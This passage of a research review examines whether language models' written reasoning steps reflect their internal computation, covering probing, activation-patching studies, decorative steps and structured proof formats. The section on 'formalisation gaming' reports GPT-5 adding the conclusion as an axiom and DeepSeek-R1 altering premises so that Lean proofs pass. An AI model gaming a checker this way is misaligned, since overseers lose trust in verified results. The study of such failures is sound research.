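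The networks that reasoned in writing needed enough steps. Writing also lets a model pick its tokens at random, so it can use randomised methods, such as estimating a count from many random trials. Xu and Sato prove, under an assumption from complexity theory, that latent reasoning without such sampling can't do as well on some counting problems.

Another explanation is that written steps let a model combine facts that rarely appear together in its training data. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of asking a model about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's pages on countries name their capitals, and its pages on cities describe their climates, but a page on a country rarely describes its capital's climate. A model trained on these pages has learned both facts, and it can connect them by first writing "the capital of France is Paris".

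Prystawski and colleagues consider a chain of variables Y₁ → Y₂ → … → Y_N, in which each variable depends directly only on the one before. The model is trained only on neighbouring pairs, and it minimises its prediction error plus a penalty that pulls its probabilities towards uniform guessing. For two variables that never appear together, only the penalty applies, so the best model gives every value the same probability. For neighbours, it learns probabilities between the true ones and uniform guessing. They prove that, for variables that are not neighbours, going through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than predicting directly.

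Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1 equally often, B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 90% of the time. If A is 1, the true probability that C is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that has never seen A and C together predicts 0.5 when it goes directly from A to C, an error of 0.32. If it has learned a matching rate of 85% for neighbours and goes through B instead, it predicts 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, an error of 0.075.

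To test this beyond simple chains, Prystawski and colleagues trained transformers on samples from ten networks of 100 variables. Each sample contained only a local group of variables, and no sample contained both variables of a test pair. Intermediate steps improved the estimates only when the training data had this local structure. Models that chose their own intermediate variables did about as well as models that received the ideal ones.

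This explains the benefit of connecting separately learned facts better than it explains long calculations, where the number of successive operations matters more. Also, not every intermediate structure helps. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with and without an intermediate structure. Writing a formal query first raised average accuracy on questions about tables from 41% to 49%, but filling in a rubric first raised average accuracy in grading chemistry answers only from 27% to 28%.

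### Dependencies in the activations

Researchers can look for a dependency graph inside the network with a probe, a simple predictor trained to read a property from the network's activations. *LLMs Think with DAGs* does this for problems from several datasets. For ProofWriter, the graphs come from the proofs supplied with the problems. One problem asks whether Fiona is nice, and its proof goes from "Fiona is cold" through green, young, smart and red to nice, using "Fiona is green" three times. GSM8K has no proofs, so GPT-5 mini extracted graphs from the worked solutions. The prompt told the model not to use raw equations or unstated background knowledge as nodes.

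The model read the problem and one statement from the graph, without the rest of the solution. The probes then used the activations at that statement to predict three properties: its depth, measured by the longest path from it to the answer; its distance from another statement; and whether an arrow connected the two. In Qwen3-14B, the probes worked best in the middle layers, around layer 25 of 40. They did much worse in three controls:

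- the model saw the statement without the problem;
- the probe saw only which words the statement contained;
- the probe trained on randomly shuffled labels.

The first two controls did somewhat better on GSM8K than on ProofWriter, perhaps because its statements are easier to tell apart by their wording.

None of these controls distinguishes whether the network encodes the arrows or only the depths of the statements. In the ProofWriter test set, an arrow connects 90% of pairs whose depths differ by one, and these pairs account for 82% of the arrows between statements one to five levels apart. A probe could therefore predict arrows well from depth alone. The graphs also come from reference solutions, not from the premises the model would cite.

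Ye, Xu and colleagues had more control in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) because they trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on synthetic word problems. If a problem said in words that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asked for Y, the training solution would compute X and Y but not E. On new problems like those in training, the model was 99% accurate and almost never computed an unnecessary quantity.

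Before the model wrote its solution, probes could predict which quantities it would need, with about 90% to 99.9% accuracy depending on the test. Even before the model read the question, probes could detect which quantities depended on which, including unnecessary ones like E. Probes on an untrained network did much worse, so this information came mainly from training.

The probes also predicted some of the model's mistakes. In one set of harder tests, they correctly classified 90% to 92% of all quantities as necessary or unnecessary, but only 17% to 24% of the unnecessary quantities that the model went on to compute. The activations had usually encoded these quantities as necessary before the solution began. Much of this model's planning therefore happened before the first written step and is not recorded in the solution.

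### Testing whether the network uses a premise

A probe shows that activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. The network might represent a dependency correctly and still get the answer by recognising a familiar problem. To find out whether it uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

*LLMs Think with DAGs* reports one such experiment, in which the researchers adjusted Qwen3-4B's activations partway through a solution to move the probes' readings closer to the reference graph, then let the model continue. On 121 problems the model had originally got wrong, with three attempts at each, the number of correct answers rose from 47 out of 363 to between 63 and 73. On problems it had originally got right, the number barely changed. This suggests that the structure matters, but the researchers compared the adjustment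 only with making no adjustment. Testing an equally large adjustment towards a wrong graph would show whether the gain depends on using the right graph.

Testing a cited premise requires a more specific change. In the earlier example of a box of 30 pens, 12 red and 18 blue, a model might cite the numbers of red and blue pens for its line that there are 6 more blue than red. We could replace the activations where it wrote 18 with those from a run in which it wrote 20, then have it write that line again.

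| What the computation used | New difference |
| --- | --- |
| red and blue pens | 20 − 12 = 8 |
| total and blue pens | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| total and red pens | 18 − 12 = 6 |

Only a result of 8 would support the citation. Predicting the new result matters because any disturbance might change what the model writes.

### What interventions have found

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used this kind of replacement on a simpler task. The model had to follow two to six links between made-up names, writing the name it reached at each step. They replaced the activations at one written name with those for a different name. Following the remaining links from that different name led to a known alternative answer.

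In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to the predicted alternative in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the same activations were put at a random position. Later steps therefore usually used the name written before them. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate was 54.8%, and it fell from 68% for two links to 30% for six. These figures include only runs that originally had the right answer and format.

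Editing the written name instead of the activations changed Qwen3-4B's answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing, the usual test, overstates how much a model relies on its steps. But they replaced activations at only one layer at a time, which leaves traces of the original name in earlier layers. Even replacing the underlying fact in the question the same way changed only 83% of answers, so part of the gap between the two methods may come from incomplete replacement.

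The replacement had no effect from about layer 20 of 36 onwards, presumably because later tokens had already retrieved the relevant information. The network's internal computation also has its own stages. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) removed different parts of a logic problem from the activations, layer by layer. The facts mattered in the earliest layers, then the logical expression and then the query, even when the prompt gave them in reverse order.

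When a model can solve a problem without its written steps, changing those steps often doesn't change its answer. Somov and colleagues had models trace the variables in a short program and then predict its output. Qwen3-235B's prediction agreed with its own trace 74% of the time but with an edited trace only 17% of the time, perhaps because it could still work out the output from the program. Ignoring a false trace is sensible, but it means the answer did not depend on the trace. In a chemistry task, where the grade is a sum of rubric points, the same model followed its rubric 83% of the time both before and after the edit.

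In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) score each step's influence on the answer. They slightly alter the numbers in a step, stop the model right after it and ask for the final answer. They measure how much the alteration changes the probability of the original answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. The step's score is the average of the two changes, so changes of 0.02 and 0.20 give a score of 0.11. They call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On MATH problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative.

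This probably overstates how many steps the model doesn't use. If a solution needs ten calculations, a model stopped after the first can't give the answer whether that calculation is right or wrong, so the step scores close to zero. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average. They also found that accuracy was largely preserved when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but the remaining steps may already contain the removed steps' results.

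Redundancy causes a similar problem. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) changed or deleted single steps and found that this rarely affected the answer, because the model could recover it from other steps. A step can therefore be part of the computation even if removing it does not change the answer.

Some steps come too late to have produced the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) tracked the probability of the answer through the reasoning of several families of models. The probability typically rose sharply, often in a single step, and then stayed high while the model kept writing. Stopping after the rise shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The later steps might still be useful as checks, since they could have revealed an error.

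All these experiments measure effects on the answer, whereas a cited premise is a claim about one step. Bogdan and colleagues came closer to testing such a claim by blocking attention to one sentence and measuring how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. They compared the results with those of a second method, in which the model rewrote the solution from that sentence onwards. Over 20 solutions, the two methods agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

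A sentence can strongly influence the model's answer without being a premise. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20, then decided to convert the number to decimal and found the correct answer, 19. That decision sharply raised its chance of success, but a derivation would not cite it as a premise, because no fact about the number follows from it. Bogdan and colleagues did not detect this effect when they made the model answer immediately after each sentence, because the model had not yet done the conversion. In general, sentences that planned or reconsidered an approach influenced the outcome more than calculations did.

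## What free text holds that the steps leave out

A sentence in which a model decides to convert 66666 to decimal can change the model's answer, but a derivation has no line for it. Long chains of thought contain many such sentences. The table sorts the sentences of an invented example, much shorter than a real one, in which a model looks for the last digit of 3¹⁰⁰.

| Line | Sentence | Kind | Atomic step? |
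| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Maybe write 3¹⁰⁰ as (3¹⁰)¹⁰, which is 59,049¹⁰. | first attempt | yes, two steps |
| 2 | That's far too big to multiply out. | abandoned attempt | no |
| 3 | Let's look at small powers instead. | plan | no |
| 4 | 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 end in 3, 9, 7, 1 and 3. | trial cases | yes, several |
| 5 | So the last digits probably repeat every four powers. | guess | no |
| 6 | 100 is a multiple of 4, so the answer should be 1. | deduction from a guess | only if line 5 is an assumption |
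| 7 | Wait, does the pattern have to continue? | doubt | no |
| 8 | The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors. | recalled fact | no, a source |
| 9 | 3⁴ ends in 1, so every power of 3⁴ does too. | recheck | yes, by repeated use of line 8 |
| 10 | 3¹⁰⁰ is (3⁴)²⁵, so it ends in 1. | recheck | yes, two steps |

A clean derivation needs only lines 8 to 10 and the fact from line 4 that 81 ends in 1. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. But it doesn't show that the model got the idea of using 3⁴ from the guess in line 5. It also leaves out the model's misjudgement of its first attempt, which would have worked because 59,049 ends in 9 and 9² ends in 1, so 59,049¹⁰ also ends in 1.

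In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) studied 30 solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview to mathematics, chemistry and physics problems. They divided each solution into segments, about 44 on average, and labelled each segment by hand as context, planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example or reflection. Reasoning was the most common, followed by planning, facts and restatements, and these four made up 91.3% of the segments. Only 41.0% of the links between segments led from a premise to a conclusion. Others led, for instance, from a plan to the step that carried it out. The labels are also useful for grading steps, because models that do this often mistake plans and reflections for errors.

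The boundaries between kinds of step are hard to draw. *ReasoningFlow* counts inductive inferences as reasoning, so its figures don't show how much of the reasoning was deductive. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) tells annotators that a deduction works out a consequence of the previous step, often with "so" or "thus", while a proposal opens a new angle, often with "perhaps". Line 5 begins with "so" but is a guess. For *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), two annotators labelled whole explanations as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Their agreement was 0.29 for a reasoning model and 0.15 for a model without special reasoning training (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A different labelling scheme raised the first figure to 0.48.

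### What the discarded structure predicts

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents LCoT2Tree, a program that extracts both a clean sequence of steps and the detours around it. The program has a language model condense a long chain of thought into a sketch of its main steps. It then splits the full text at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", matches each piece to steps in the sketch, and labels it as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification. In the resulting tree, returning to an earlier step starts a new branch. In the example above, the sketch would probably omit the first attempt, but the tree would keep it as a branch.

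They trained a classifier to predict from the tree whether the final answer was correct. Half the answers in the data were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. Across five models, the classifier's average accuracy ranged from 71% to 77%, compared with 67% to 72% for one that used only the length of the text. The difference was largest on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many subjects, where accuracy for QwQ-32B rose from 58.0% to 72.6%. On programming problems, the tree barely improved accuracy for DeepSeek-R1.

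The detours may therefore contain useful information about correctness. But the comparison was with length, not with the sketch, so it doesn't show how much of that information a clean sequence would keep.

Some wrong solutions branched too much, exploring many alternatives at a single point, while others branched too little, going straight to a late step or skipping the analysis in between. A clean extraction makes the two kinds hard to tell apart because it removes the extra branches from the first. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) found a related pattern, in which correct solutions more often followed exploration with monitoring or renewed analysis.

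Jiang and colleagues also used the classifier to choose the best of ten answers to difficult programming problems. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the chosen answer was correct 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.9% when they chose the shortest response and 55.4% when they used a model that grades steps. These percentages fit a test of 65 problems, in which case the classifier's choices solved three more problems than the shortest responses and four more than the step grader's choices. The tree also can't detect a wrong calculation in a well-organised solution, which is the kind of error that step checks find.

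Extraction can also make a discovery look easier than it was. In the 121-step heptagon solution that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model abandoned a trigonometric approach after about 20 steps. It then proposed and dropped many ways of cutting up the heptagon before noticing that the points divide both sides of the triangle in the ratio 1 : 4 : 2. A clean derivation could start with that ratio and omit the failed attempts.

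### Inferences that are not deductions

No further information can undo a valid deduction from true premises. The guess in line 5 has no such guarantee, and trying more cases wouldn't provide one. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it equals 41². An entailment check is right to reject a general claim inferred from examples, but the guess can still be good reasoning, since it may lead the model to a proof.

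Other inferences have the same weakness, and each would need information that an atomic step doesn't record.

| Inference | Example | What a step would need to record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| induction from cases | the last digits of 3¹ to 3⁵ suggest a cycle of four | which cases the model tried, how it chose them and any exceptions |
| analogy | a triangle's area is half its base times its height, so a pyramid's volume may be too | the two things compared and which features correspond |
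| likelihood | two forecasts predict rain, so it will probably rain | a probability and whether the evidence is independent |
| best explanation | the lawn is wet, so it probably rained | the rival explanations and the evidence for and against each |

The analogy gives a wrong result, because a pyramid's volume is a third of its base area times its height. Recording the correspondence would at least show a checker what to question.

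Suppose two forecasts both predict rain, each is right 80% of the time, and rain and no rain are equally likely beforehand. If the forecasts are independent, the chance of rain is 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. If the second forecaster only copied the first, the chance stays at 80%. The step therefore needs a probability and a record of where each forecast came from.

An inference to the best explanation may also have to be withdrawn. If the model is later told that the street is dry, a sprinkler becomes a better explanation for the wet lawn than rain. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which trains models in this kind of reasoning, counts such a change as backtracking. The DAG-Math graph cannot record it, because every earlier line remains available as a premise. Recording it would require a second kind of arrow for evidence against a claim, and a status for each claim that can change from "supported"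 to "withdrawn".

We can turn any of these inferences into a deduction by adding a premise, such as "the pattern continues". The step would then pass an entailment check, but the conclusion would be no more certain, because the doubt would move to the premise. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues' catch-all rule could hold the guess in line 5, but only by labelling it "deduction".

Mathematicians usually replace a guess with a proof eventually, but the final answer in a medical diagnosis may be the best explanation of the symptoms. A format that accepts only deductions would exclude the inference to that explanation, which is the most important step in the diagnosis.

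### How many problems fit the format

Some evidence on coverage comes from the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built for DAG-Math. They used Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems with difficulties from 1 to 10, and constructed each graph in three stages:

1. OpenAI's o4-mini received a problem with its correct solution and rewrote the solution as single assertions. SymPy and GPT-4o checked them, and one error was enough to reject the whole set.
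2. The same model chose a minimal set of premises for each assertion. If the graph was still not closed after five attempts, the process returned to the first stage. If a second set of assertions also failed five times, they dropped the problem. OpenAI's o3 then checked the dependencies.
3. A Qwen3 model wrote a justification for each step, using only the problem and the listed premises.

| Difficulty | Problems | Graphs completed | Success rate |
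| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up to 1 | 124 | 119 | 96.0% |
| 1 to 2 | 363 | 343 | 94.5% |
| 2 to 3 | 197 | 182 | 92.4% |
| 3 to 4 | 746 | 665 | 89.1% |
| 4 to 5 | 1,304 | 1,072 | 82.2% |
| 5 to 6 | 649 | 498 | 76.7% |

The table's counts of completed graphs add up to 2,879, but the text gives 2,894. The benchmark excludes problems with a difficulty above 6 to keep it reliable, so the success rate for the hardest problems is unknown.

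When a model fails to write a solution as atomic steps, a better model might still succeed. But the conditions also favoured success, since the model started from finished, correct solutions, was allowed repeated attempts and was told to leave out irrelevant steps. The results therefore show how often a model can write a suitable derivation of a known answer, not how much of a real chain of thought could be written this way.

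Some steps had no equivalent in code even in the 50 completed graphs that people checked. One was the statement that each arrangement of hats corresponds to a permutation of three people. Another was a plan to count all the arrangements and subtract the invalid ones. The calculation would work without the plan, but it needs the statement to connect it to the question. If the task is to give three people their hats back so that nobody gets their own, code can confirm that 6 − 4 = 2, but not that permutations are the right thing to count.

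The format does keep some plans in its explanations of the steps. In the third stage, the Qwen3 model must explain why each step is needed, and a sample explanation begins with a plan to exclude numbers divisible by 2, 3 or 5. But the model writes these explanations after the other stages have fixed the steps, so the plan they describe, though sensible, may differ from the one that produced the solution.

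### When the formula means something else

A program can verify a formula that doesn't mean what the original sentence meant. If a model writes both the translation and the proof, a translation error might make a proof succeed that would fail with a correct translation. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) call this formalisation gaming in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* and define it by the error's effect, whether or not the model intended it.

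They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from a set called Multi-LogiEval. The models had to translate the premises into Lean axioms, then prove the conclusion or its negation, or report that they could do neither. There were two set-ups:

- In a single pass, the model wrote the translation and proof together. Sometimes it chose its own answer. In other runs, the prompt told it to prove the conclusion true or to prove it false, with or without a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.
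- In two stages, the model first wrote the axioms and the statement to prove. It then received them again, with instructions to add a proof without changing them.

In a single pass, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the code, and the researchers found no evidence of systematic gaming. When the models chose their own answers, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct. When told to prove something that didn't follow, they usually reported failure. The researchers also looked for problems where a model had proved both the conclusion and its negation, a sign of inconsistent translation. On FOLIO, at most 4 such cases per condition remained after they removed problems with contradictory premises or wrong labels. On Multi-LogiEval there were 3 to 11 per condition, and the researchers traced 27 of the 60 errors behind them to unfaithful translation and the rest to the dataset.

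The two-stage results were worse. GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, despite the instructions. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. A program can detect these additions by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it mistranslated premises in the first stage, and the comparison can't detect those errors because there is no earlier version to compare against.

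In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 kept Tokyo and the last summer Olympics separate. It couldn't connect them, so it added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics. This made the premise identical to the conclusion, so the proof was trivial. Its answer, "true", matched the official one, so neither Lean nor a check of the answer would reveal that it had changed the premise.

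The study may have undercounted translation errors. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the translations, and it missed both DeepSeek-R1's change to the Olympics premise and a case in which "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores. Checking the translation is therefore a separate task that requires keeping the original sentence next to its formula.

### The cost of a fixed format

Writing in a fixed format can also lower a model's accuracy. Most studies of this effect use JSON, a data format with named fields. A prompt can request the format, or a program can enforce it through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format.

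In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of the accuracy loss to requesting a format rather than enforcing it. For six models with downloadable weights, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, while enforcement accounted for 1.6 points. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy from the request.

In a later comparison, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompt and the expected format the same and changed only whether a program enforced the format. Accuracy was generally as high or higher with enforcement, especially when the program also excluded impossible answers. Suppose a model would give the right answer 60% of the time and, 20% of the time, a word where the question needs a number. If the program blocks the words, the model's chance of being right rises to 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%.

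The proof of this benefit assumes that the reasoning is fixed and that enforcement affects only the answer. It doesn't cover formats imposed on the reasoning itself, which may exclude good solutions as well as bad ones. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on the 2026 AIME problems by 6.6 points.

Results on enforcement still conflict. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B but by only 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points.

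Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested a more demanding JSON format, with fields for the known values, the approach and step-by-step work with verification. Fan also asked for the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of JSON from that of longer instructions. The table shows accuracy on difficult MATH problems.

| Model | Short prompt, free reasoning | Same content in prose | Same content in JSON |
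| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from responses cut off by the length limit, but GPT-4o mini's loss remained even when its limit was four times as high. In *The Format Tax*, Haiku 4.5 lost nothing on MATH problems, so the loss probably depends on the format's complexity, the difficulty of the problems and the length limit.

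These tests didn't require a list of premises for every step. In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, that requirement didn't lower GPT-4.1's accuracy.

A model can avoid most of the drop in score by reasoning freely first and filling in the format afterwards. In Fan's test, Haiku scored 89.0% without a format, 54.3% when it reasoned inside one, and 82.0% when it filled in the format afterwards. This recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini. Nguyen and colleagues also often got better results this way, though Qwen3-8B did better inside JSON on a task of joining the last letters of names.

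The model writes the steps after it has found an answer, so they may leave out the route it took or replace it with a neater one. Keeping the free-text reasoning alongside the steps preserves that information.

### Full formal proof and a middle format

Models can now write much of the Lean code themselves, which weakens Zhang and colleagues' objection that translating questions into Lean takes too much expert effort. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models such as GPT-4 succeeded in only 10% to 15% of proofs when they wrote both the translation and the proof. In Kim and colleagues' own test, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 proved the conclusion or its negation in 57% to 73% of the solutions that Lean accepted when they chose their own answers. Some of the remaining problems had no provable answer.

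The translation can still be wrong. Software has an advantage because a program is already in a formal language, and only the property to prove needs translating. For a word problem, someone has to translate the entire question, and the hat and Olympics examples show how a valid proof can answer a different question.

If a problem has a reliable formal statement and we only want to know whether a result is true, a full formal proof is better than a middle format because it checks every inference. A middle format is more useful when the question is still in prose, when the argument includes likelihoods or explanations, or when we want to examine the reasoning a model wrote. It should keep each original sentence and add its kind, premises, current status and, where possible, a formula.

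For the last digit of 3¹⁰⁰, such a record would mark line 5 as a guess based on line 4, line 6 as a conclusion that depends on it, and line 10 as a separate derivation of the same answer. Lean could check the derivation, and a reader could still see that the model first found the answer by guessing.
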